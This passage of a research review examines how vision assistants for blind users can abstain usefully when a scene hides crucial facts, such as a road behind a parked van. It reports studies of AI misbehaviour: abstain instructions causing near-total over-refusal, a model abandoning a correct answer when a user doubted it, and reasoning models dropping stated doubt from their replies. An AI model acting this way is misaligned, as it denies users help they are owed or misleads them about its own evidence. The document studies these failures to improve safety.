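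- L_RC compares how likely the correct reasoning and reply are after the right token and after the wrong one. It penalises the model unless the right token makes them clearly more likely, so that a model that chooses U doesn't go on to answer anyway.

The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first trained only the routing head, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained the head together with a small set of weights added to the main model. They used 1,226 VAD-R questions for training and held back another 300 for testing.

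The 3B model correctly chose between answering and abstaining on 86.33% of questions, up from 56.67%, and the 7B model did so on 88.67%, up from 59.33%. A model that always answered would have scored 50%. Accuracy on three ordinary visual tests changed by less than one percentage point, so the gain didn't come from a general reluctance to answer.

For the 3B model, leaving out both L_margin and L_RC reduced the score to 73%, and adding either one alone brought it to about 78%. With L_margin alone, the reply contradicted the chosen token in 11% of cases. Adding L_RC cut this to less than 1%.

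The routing head added little to the final choice. For the 7B model, the token scores alone were just as accurate, at 88.33%, and a simple probe on an unmodified model reached 87.33%. Rep2Act's main advantage over such a probe is in the content of its replies. The 3B version of the probe system began each abstention with a fixed apology, then left the unmodified model to explain why it was abstaining. It chose correctly 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies were correct in content, because many gave the wrong reason for abstaining.

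The gain shrank to less than five percentage points on other tests. The 3B model's score rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. Under TUBench's own scoring it did slightly better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is an old model and easy to beat. The UNK-VQA result is more worrying for a vision assistant because that test uses everyday photos, as VAD-R does. A model that has learned to notice missing information in one collection of photos may still overlook it in another.

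Rep2Act's 50% threshold also corresponds to a penalty of only k = 1. A developer could raise the threshold, but the model would then answer fewer of the answerable questions. If the 3B model's estimates follow bell curves like those in the earlier examples, a threshold that let it answer only 1% of unanswerable questions would let it answer only about 40% of answerable ones. If it could answer only one unanswerable question in 10,000, it would answer only about 5% of answerable ones.

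### Dr. No changes the model while it runs

Hasanov and colleagues steer a model towards abstaining without retraining it. Their method, Dr. No, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features are more active when the model abstains, and others when it answers.

To find them, the researchers made multiple-choice questions from a set of photographs. They made some unanswerable by swapping the picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false assumption or removing the right option. They kept only cases that the model had handled correctly, then chose the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering. As the model reads a new question, Dr. No changes its hidden state h to

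h + g · α · (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A and v_C are the combined directions of the abstaining and answering features, and α sets the strength. The gate g ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when the abstaining features are already active, so the adjustment is smaller for ordinary questions.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods on LLaVA 1.6, a 7B model. In the first, they told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. In the second, they rejected answers whose confidence fell below a threshold, and they tried this with six measures of confidence. The table gives the UNK-VQA results, using the best of the six measures for the second method. The balance is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either is low.

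| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

The instruction made the model decline almost everything, the most extreme over-refusal in the comparison. Dr. No did best, but only by 1.4 points. Steering the hidden state without the sparse autoencoder scored 38.2, so the autoencoder added very little.

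Dr. No's results on MM-UPD depended on why a question was unanswerable. The table shows the share of question pairs that each method got entirely right.

| What was wrong | No change | Instruction | Best threshold | Dr. No | Dr. No with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right option was missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.5% |
| The options didn't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 55.5% |
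| The image didn't fit the question | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Dr. No was best on its own only when the image didn't fit the question. When the right option was missing, it did far worse than a confidence threshold. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that its features mainly detect mismatches between image and question. If the right option is missing, the image still fits the question, and the model can form a plausible answer. A road partly hidden by a van poses a similar difficulty, because the image shows a road and "clear" is a plausible answer.

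In a text-only version, Dr. No helped with mathematics but not with questions that required the model to combine several facts. The researchers suspect that the need to abstain appears only as the model combines the facts, after Dr. No has read the model's features. "Can I go?" may cause the same problem, since answering it also requires combining several facts.

The effect of steering may also depend on the instructions. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) added an "evidence is missing" direction to Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states while it answered questions about videos that did show the answer. Abstentions rose only from 0% to 1% under ordinary instructions, but from 11% to 54% when the instructions allowed "I don't know". In a LLaVA video model, steering raised abstentions even without that allowance, so developers would have to test each model separately.

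### When the user presses

Training a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it will keep abstaining when the user presses for an answer. A person who needs to get home may reply, "Just tell me, is it clear?" HumblePRM, Rep2Act and Dr. No tested only single questions, so they don't show how a model responds to a follow-up like this. In the live-video study, ChatGPT gave up a correct answer after one doubtful question from the user, and a model may give up an abstention just as easily.

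Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that vision-language models still relied too much on text after reinforcement learning, and that misleading captions could sway them. A user's hopeful "It looks clear to me" is also text that may contradict the picture or go beyond what it shows.

A model can also express doubt in its written reasoning and then leave that doubt out of its reply. Pramono and colleagues found this in 24% of the replies in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had invented an answer. On some of the tests, that version abstained less often than the one without extended reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often when it reasoned first, so the effect depends on how developers trained the reasoning.

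Developers could train on short conversations instead of single questions. In half of them, the user presses for an answer without providing new evidence, and the model earns its reward only if it still abstains. In the other half, the user turns the phone and reveals the road, and the model must report what it sees. Without the second half, the model might learn never to change its answer.

If a selector receives only the picture and the original question, pressure in later messages can't affect its decision. But it would also miss useful facts in those messages, such as that the street is one-way.

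### Scenes that differ by one hidden fact

To judge physical safety, a model needs to learn that a plausible answer isn't enough when a hidden fact could change it. Ordinary photos are poor training data for this. If most roads behind parked vans are empty, a model that always says "clear" will usually be right.

Pramono and colleagues offer one way to make better data. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs. In the simplest pairs, two videos show the same event. One shows how it turns out, such as which way a seesaw tips. In the other, a wall blocks the view or the video stops too early. In half of all the pairs, the video stays the same and the question changes to one the video can't answer. Because the simulator records everything that happens, nobody has to label the outcome.

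They score each model with

accuracy × (abstention rate on unanswerable items − abstention rate on answerable items)

and count a negative result as zero. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never does. Without any mention of abstaining in the instructions, the best of 16 models scored 0.292 out of 1. With explicit permission to say "I don't know", the best score was 0.568.

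The same approach could work at a kerb. A simulator would create a street with a parked van, then vary whether a car is behind the van and whether the camera can see past it. The question would be "Is there a car on the road to the left?"

| Camera view | A car is there | No car is there |
|---|---|---|
| The van hides the road | "I cannot tell" | "I cannot tell" |
| The road is in view | "Yes" | "No" |

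In the top row, the two pictures are identical and only the hidden fact differs. The model must give the same reply to both, because nothing in the pictures could justify different replies.

Pairing also makes guessing unprofitable without an enormous penalty. Let q be the share of blocked scenes that hide a car. Saying "No" in those scenes earns, on average,

(1 − q) − kq

which is above zero whenever q < 1/(1 + k). With k = 9 and a car behind one van in 20, guessing earns 0.5 points and beats abstaining. If half of the scenes hide a car, it loses four. A model trained on such pairs would overestimate how often vans hide cars, so a developer shouldn't use its confidence as an estimate of danger on real streets.

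The pairs have to rule out shortcuts. If vans appear only in scenes that call for "I cannot tell", the model may learn to abstain whenever it sees a van, so some scenes should include vans that hide nothing important. Similarly, when Reddy and colleagues made their ambiguous pictures, they removed the word "safely" from the questions and used three different image generators so that neither the wording nor the picture style would reveal the answer. They also point out that adding noise to clear pictures teaches a model to react to poor image quality rather than missing information. Many of the blocked views should therefore be sharp.

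The training data should also cover more than one kind of missing information. When Pramono and colleagues steered models with directions learned from blocked views, the effect carried over well to other kinds of video, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions from 11% to 75%. Directions learned from the videos that stopped too early raised them only to 15%. A model trained only on views blocked by parked vans might therefore fail to recognise that a still photo can't show how soon a distant car will arrive. Other pairs could hide a digit of a dose under glare or a downward step behind a trolley.

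None of these projects has trained a model on paired scenes about physical safety. Pramono and colleagues used their paired scenes only for testing and left fine-tuning on the hidden-outcome videos to future work. HumblePRM comes closest, since its pictures are about possible dangers, but the pictures aren't paired and few of its questions are about moving through a place.

Simulated streets would also look cleaner than the footage blind people film. Developers could add real pairs by recording a junction with a phone at chest height and a fixed camera that sees the whole road, without anyone crossing. They should keep entire streets out of the training data and test on those, because Rep2Act's results show that what a model learns may transfer poorly to pictures from a different source.

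## How should an assistant say "I cannot tell" so that it helps?

Even if training teaches an assistant to say "I cannot tell" whenever a parked van hides the road, those words alone don't help the person at the kerb, who still has to get home.

People dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States prewritten AI replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were right, some were wrong and, for most participants, two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the right answers, and they preferred even the wrong answers to refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

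A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as not having found enough relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when two of the 18 replies were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were.

Nobody in the experiment had to act on an answer, so the ratings don't show what people would want before taking a pill. But a user who finds refusals this frustrating may switch to an app that guesses. Explaining each refusal may not prevent that, because about 29% of the VizWiz questions were unanswerable, a higher rate than four refusals in 18 (22%). The assistant also has to help the user get an answer.

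When an assistant can't tell, it can usefully say what it sees, what is missing, what would settle the question and who else could help. If glare covers the dose on a box of tablets, the assistant could say, "I can read the name, but glare hides the dose. You could tilt the box, or I can call a volunteer." This tells the user what is wrong and gives them two ways to find out the dose, whereas "I can't read this" would leave them guessing at the problem.

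The user must also be able to do any check the assistant suggests. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues offer sample replies for future assistants. One advises checking the softness and smell of fruit before eating it, which works without sight. Another identifies a chocolate cake and tells the user to check the label for allergens, but a blind user may need the app to read that label.

### One question, three replies

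The person at the kerb asks, "Can I go?" The camera shows that the walk sign is on, but a parked van hides the road to the left.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| False assurance | "Yes, the walk sign is on and the road looks clear. You're good to go!" |
| Blanket disclaimer | "I can't help with crossing roads. Please ask someone nearby." |
| Useful abstention | "I cannot tell if it's safe to cross. The walk sign is on. A parked van on your left hides the road." |

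The false assurance starts with a fact, which makes the rest more believable. The assistant then says "The road looks clear", which assumes the hidden stretch is empty, and "You're good to go!", which gives the user permission to act on that guess.

The blanket disclaimer avoids wrongly calling the crossing safe, but it leaves out what the walk sign shows, which the assistant can see. It also gives no reason, so the user can't tell whether the problem is the van, the camera or a company rule. The advice to "ask someone nearby" doesn't help a user who is alone.

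The useful abstention begins with the doubt because the person may take "The walk sign is on" as permission and start crossing before hearing the rest. It mentions the van so that the person knows where the blind spot is and can listen for traffic there. It gives the van's position relative to the person rather than the picture because blind users in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found directions such as "top left of the image" hard to act on.

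This reply takes about seven seconds at 180 words per minute. The assistant should then stop so that the person can listen. Be My AI's replies in that study's diary phase had a median length of 160 words per interaction, which takes 53 seconds at the same speed. A warning at the end of a reply that long would come far too late.

If the person asks what would help, the assistant can continue: "Please stay on the pavement. I'd need to see past the van, and you can't show me that safely from here. Someone beside you may be able to look. There's another signalled crossing one block to your right." It should mention the other crossing only if it has reliable map data.

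### "I'm not sure, but it looks clear"

A developer might prefer a hedged answer to abstaining, and hedges change what people do. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a language model and less reliant on it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites other research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong.

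On the half-visible road from the earlier example, saying "safe" had an average loss of 1,200, compared with 1 for abstaining. Even if a hedge were so effective that only 5% of people acted on the answer, the average loss would still be 60, so the all-clear would remain unacceptable. Hedging a warning is much less risky, because a needless wait usually does little harm.

People also interpret the same hedge differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. Models' hedges also often don't match their internal confidence, according to research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). An assistant avoids both problems when it describes the gap in the evidence, as in "A van hides the road."

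Blind users usually hear these words, and human speakers also express doubt through their voices. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) summarises research which found that doubtful speech tends to be slower, with more pauses and a rising tone at the end. A synthetic voice that says "I'm not sure" as briskly as "The light is green" leaves out those cues. Adding pauses would waste time at a kerb, and a listener who has sped up the speech might miss them. Stating the doubt in plain words at the start is safer.

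The closest test with blind people is MacLeod and colleagues' caption experiment. According to Chen and colleagues, its wordings included "there's a small chance I could be wrong" and a version that gave the chance as 20%. The experiment collected only ratings, so it is still unknown how such wording affects blind people's reliance. A new test could use the scoring from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which participants gained a point for relying on a correct AI answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. It would need more than the 25 people in each of those experiments.

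### When warnings are usually wrong

People tend to respond less often and more slowly to an alarm that has often been false, which psychologists call the "cry-wolf effect". In laboratory experiments, many people respond to a share of alarms that roughly matches the share that have been true.

If users of a vision assistant also heeded warnings only as often as the warnings were real, a more sensitive detector could protect them less. Suppose one assistant detects 95% of hazards, but only 40% of its warnings are real. Its users would heed 40% of the warnings and so stop for 38% of the hazards. If another assistant detects only 80% of hazards, but 90% of its warnings are real, its users would stop for 72%. People also consider how bad the danger would be, so blind pedestrians might heed a doubtful traffic warning more often than such warnings are real.

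If the assistant gives the same disclaimer at every crossing, the user learns nothing from it about the current one. Users have a reason to keep listening if the assistant says "I cannot tell" only when the evidence is poor, and says why, such as a van blocking the view.

Even accurate messages can be a burden if there are too many. According to *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a constant stream of sounds and vibrations can make people navigate worse by overloading the senses they rely on. One system in the survey announces only the three to five most relevant kinds of object in each frame, and says "three persons" instead of announcing each one. An assistant could similarly mention a blind spot once and repeat it only if the user asks again or the view changes.

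### Asking for a better view

Another photo often solves the problem. In the diary phase of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, users sometimes found that the information they needed was missing from the picture or unreadable. Taking more photos resolved 66% of those cases.

Better photos also reduce misreading. *It's trained by non-disabled people* tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products correctly when the photo had no quality problems, 75% when it had at least one, and 69% when it had several.

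Be My AI's advice on taking photos was often too general to help. It told people to hold the camera steady or make sure the room was well lit when the problem was that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame. One participant wanted short directions such as "tilt left". Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest having the user turn a can slowly until the app plays a sound, so the user doesn't have to judge when the label is in view.

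The instructions must also work without sight. *Audo-Sight* (2026) gives "Follow signs" as an example of advice that an assistant for blind people should avoid. Eight legally blind people tested that system remotely with existing pictures. This kept them safe, but it couldn't show whether they could have taken better pictures themselves.

Asking for a better view can be dangerous. "Step back" is fine in a kitchen but could send someone off the edge of a railway platform that the camera isn't facing. The assistant should first ask the person to move the object or turn the phone. It should ask for a step only if the person has checked the ground with a cane or the assistant can currently see it. At the kerb, it should never ask anyone to lean out past the van, and once the person is in the road, it shouldn't ask for a picture.

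Taking pictures also requires attention. One participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study said she wouldn't use the app on the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. The assistant should therefore stop after one or two failed attempts and offer another way to get the answer. Stopping early also limits the chances of a false clear.

Continuous guidance can correct mistakes sooner. In *Touvigation* (2026), which guided blind and low-vision people to objects in unfamiliar rooms, one participant gained confidence when the system immediately corrected a wrong turn. Another "dared to walk boldly" because the guidance kept matching the room. That confidence is useful while the guidance is right, but it would make a sudden error more dangerous. In a small study in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, an AI on smart glasses sent one person to search the wrong side of a room for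 about four minutes.

### Handing over to a person

A human helper is useful only if they can supply what the assistant lacks. If a van blocks the assistant's view of the road from the kerb, a remote volunteer looking through the same camera can't see past it either.

| What is missing | Who might help |
|---|---|
| The label is sharp, but the model is unsure of a digit | A remote volunteer, who can read the same picture |
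| The label is out of frame | A remote volunteer, who can direct the camera |
| The van hides the road | Someone at the kerb, who can look past it |
| The user doesn't know if two medicines are safe together | A pharmacist |
| The user is often unsure at the same crossing | An orientation and mobility specialist |

Delay matters much more when crossing a road than when reading a label. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that volunteers on the original VizWiz service often answered late, and that human help still has problems with availability, training and privacy. If a helper joins the call after a minute, the assistant can pass on the user's question and what was missing from the picture. It shouldn't pass on "The walk sign is on", because the sign may have changed. A helper who has just joined may not yet understand the scene, like a driver who has just taken over a car.

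The assistant also shouldn't promise that a human will say when to cross. Aira's agents and the mobility specialists on Be My Eyes won't tell a user when to go, and the specialists won't engage at all during a crossing. Any handover to a human therefore has to happen while the person is still on the pavement.

An earlier experiment cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that in-person help was faster and less error-prone than remote help. However, blind people were more aware of their surroundings with the remote helper, perhaps because they did more of the navigating themselves.

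An assistant should ask before connecting the user to a human helper. More than half of the 86 blind and low-vision people surveyed for *It's trained by non-disabled people* preferred to use only AI when privacy mattered most. Someone checking a pregnancy test may prefer taking another photo to getting a stranger's help.

### Protocols that still need testing

*From White Canes to Edge AI*, published in November 2026, lists five protocols for vision assistants. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues proposed them after their diary study but did not test them.

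| Protocol | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| State visible facts in neutral language | Diary participants asked for this |
| Learn the user's preferences | Users tried to set them in Be My AI, which couldn't remember them between sessions |
| Leave out details that don't serve the user's goal | Nine of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' 11 participants practised stating a goal, and most liked it |
| Say when an image is too dark, blurred or ambiguous | Nahar and colleagues tested reasons for refusing, but in text and without recruiting blind people |
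| Hand over to a human when the task exceeds the model's limits | Blind people already use human helpers, but neither work reports a test of an AI handing over to one |

None of this evidence shows whether the protocols prevent injuries. Leaving out details could even cause an injury if the assistant didn't mention an open manhole because the user had asked it to find a bus stop. The assistant should therefore put warnings about immediate hazards ahead of the user's stated goal.

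The fourth protocol also depends on the assistant detecting its own uncertainty. *AIDEN* (2025) describes a prototype for visually impaired people that can't alert users in real time when its confidence is low. The paper says existing commercial apps have the same limitation and warns that users could trust a false report of a clear path.

Testing with blind people is still uncommon. The survey confirmed it for only five of the 22 systems it compared. Of the 82 participants in those five tests, 21 were sighted people wearing blindfolds. Blindfolded people lack the listening and travel skills that a blind person may have built up over decades, so their reactions to "I cannot tell" may be a poor guide to how blind people would react.

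### Is it paternalistic to abstain?

A blind person who has crossed roads alone for 30 years may feel insulted to get no answer from a phone. "Ask a sighted person" can also be dismissive, as if the user hadn't thought of that or always had someone to ask. One diary-study participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Another blind user, in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, objected when an AI left out parts of a picture it had judged inappropriate.

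This objection is strong against withholding facts, but much weaker against an assistant declining to call a road clear when it can't see the road. A sighted friend looking through the same camera couldn't see past the van either, and admitting that wouldn't be condescending.

The traveller's skill affects how useful the facts are. An experienced traveller may need to hear only that a van is on the left, while a beginner may also want a reminder to wait and listen. However skilled the traveller is, the assistant still cannot see the hidden road.

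The survey also discusses an argument by Bennett and colleagues that technology should support both independence and interdependence, meaning cooperation between people with different abilities. On this view, handing over to a human is part of good design and not just a response to failure. That is persuasive if the user can choose the helper, but less so if the assistant sends every hard question to whoever is nearby.

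### What users should be able to change

The case for letting users set preferences is that they know their own needs. Some of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants wanted detailed descriptions in unfamiliar places but very short answers when they were rushing, and suggested a "hurry mode". One said that before going out, it would be enough to hear "no stain, it's good to go". A wrong answer about a shirt might embarrass the user, who can reasonably accept that risk to save time.

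For roads, the case for fixed limits is stronger. A user may choose a setting at home, months before reaching a crossing where it matters, and without knowing how often the model is wrong. The users most drawn to a switch that turns off abstentions may also be most at risk from using it, because they may be less able to spot wrong answers. Nahar and colleagues measured people's need for closure, their preference for certainty over ambiguity. On a five-point accuracy scale, people with a high need rated right answers 0.72 points above wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. Those with a high need also preferred the AI that never refused.

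Popularity is a poor guide to which designs help users. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites an experiment on a visual task in which the designs that reduced over-reliance most were the ones crowdworkers liked least.

Fixed limits treat a skilled traveller and a beginner alike, and a company can set them too broadly to protect itself. An assistant would respect users' judgement more if it gave an honest estimate, such as "A car is coming at about one in eight moments like this", and let adults decide whether to take the risk. But current models' confidence is too unreliable for that, and an invented figure would make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

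Users could still control the length and order of replies, the reference points for directions, when the assistant offers human help, and whether it guesses about things like clothes. No setting should let the assistant call a road clear when it hasn't seen enough of it. In hurry mode, the reply at the kerb could shrink to "Can't tell. Van on left," but it shouldn't shrink to "Walk sign on."
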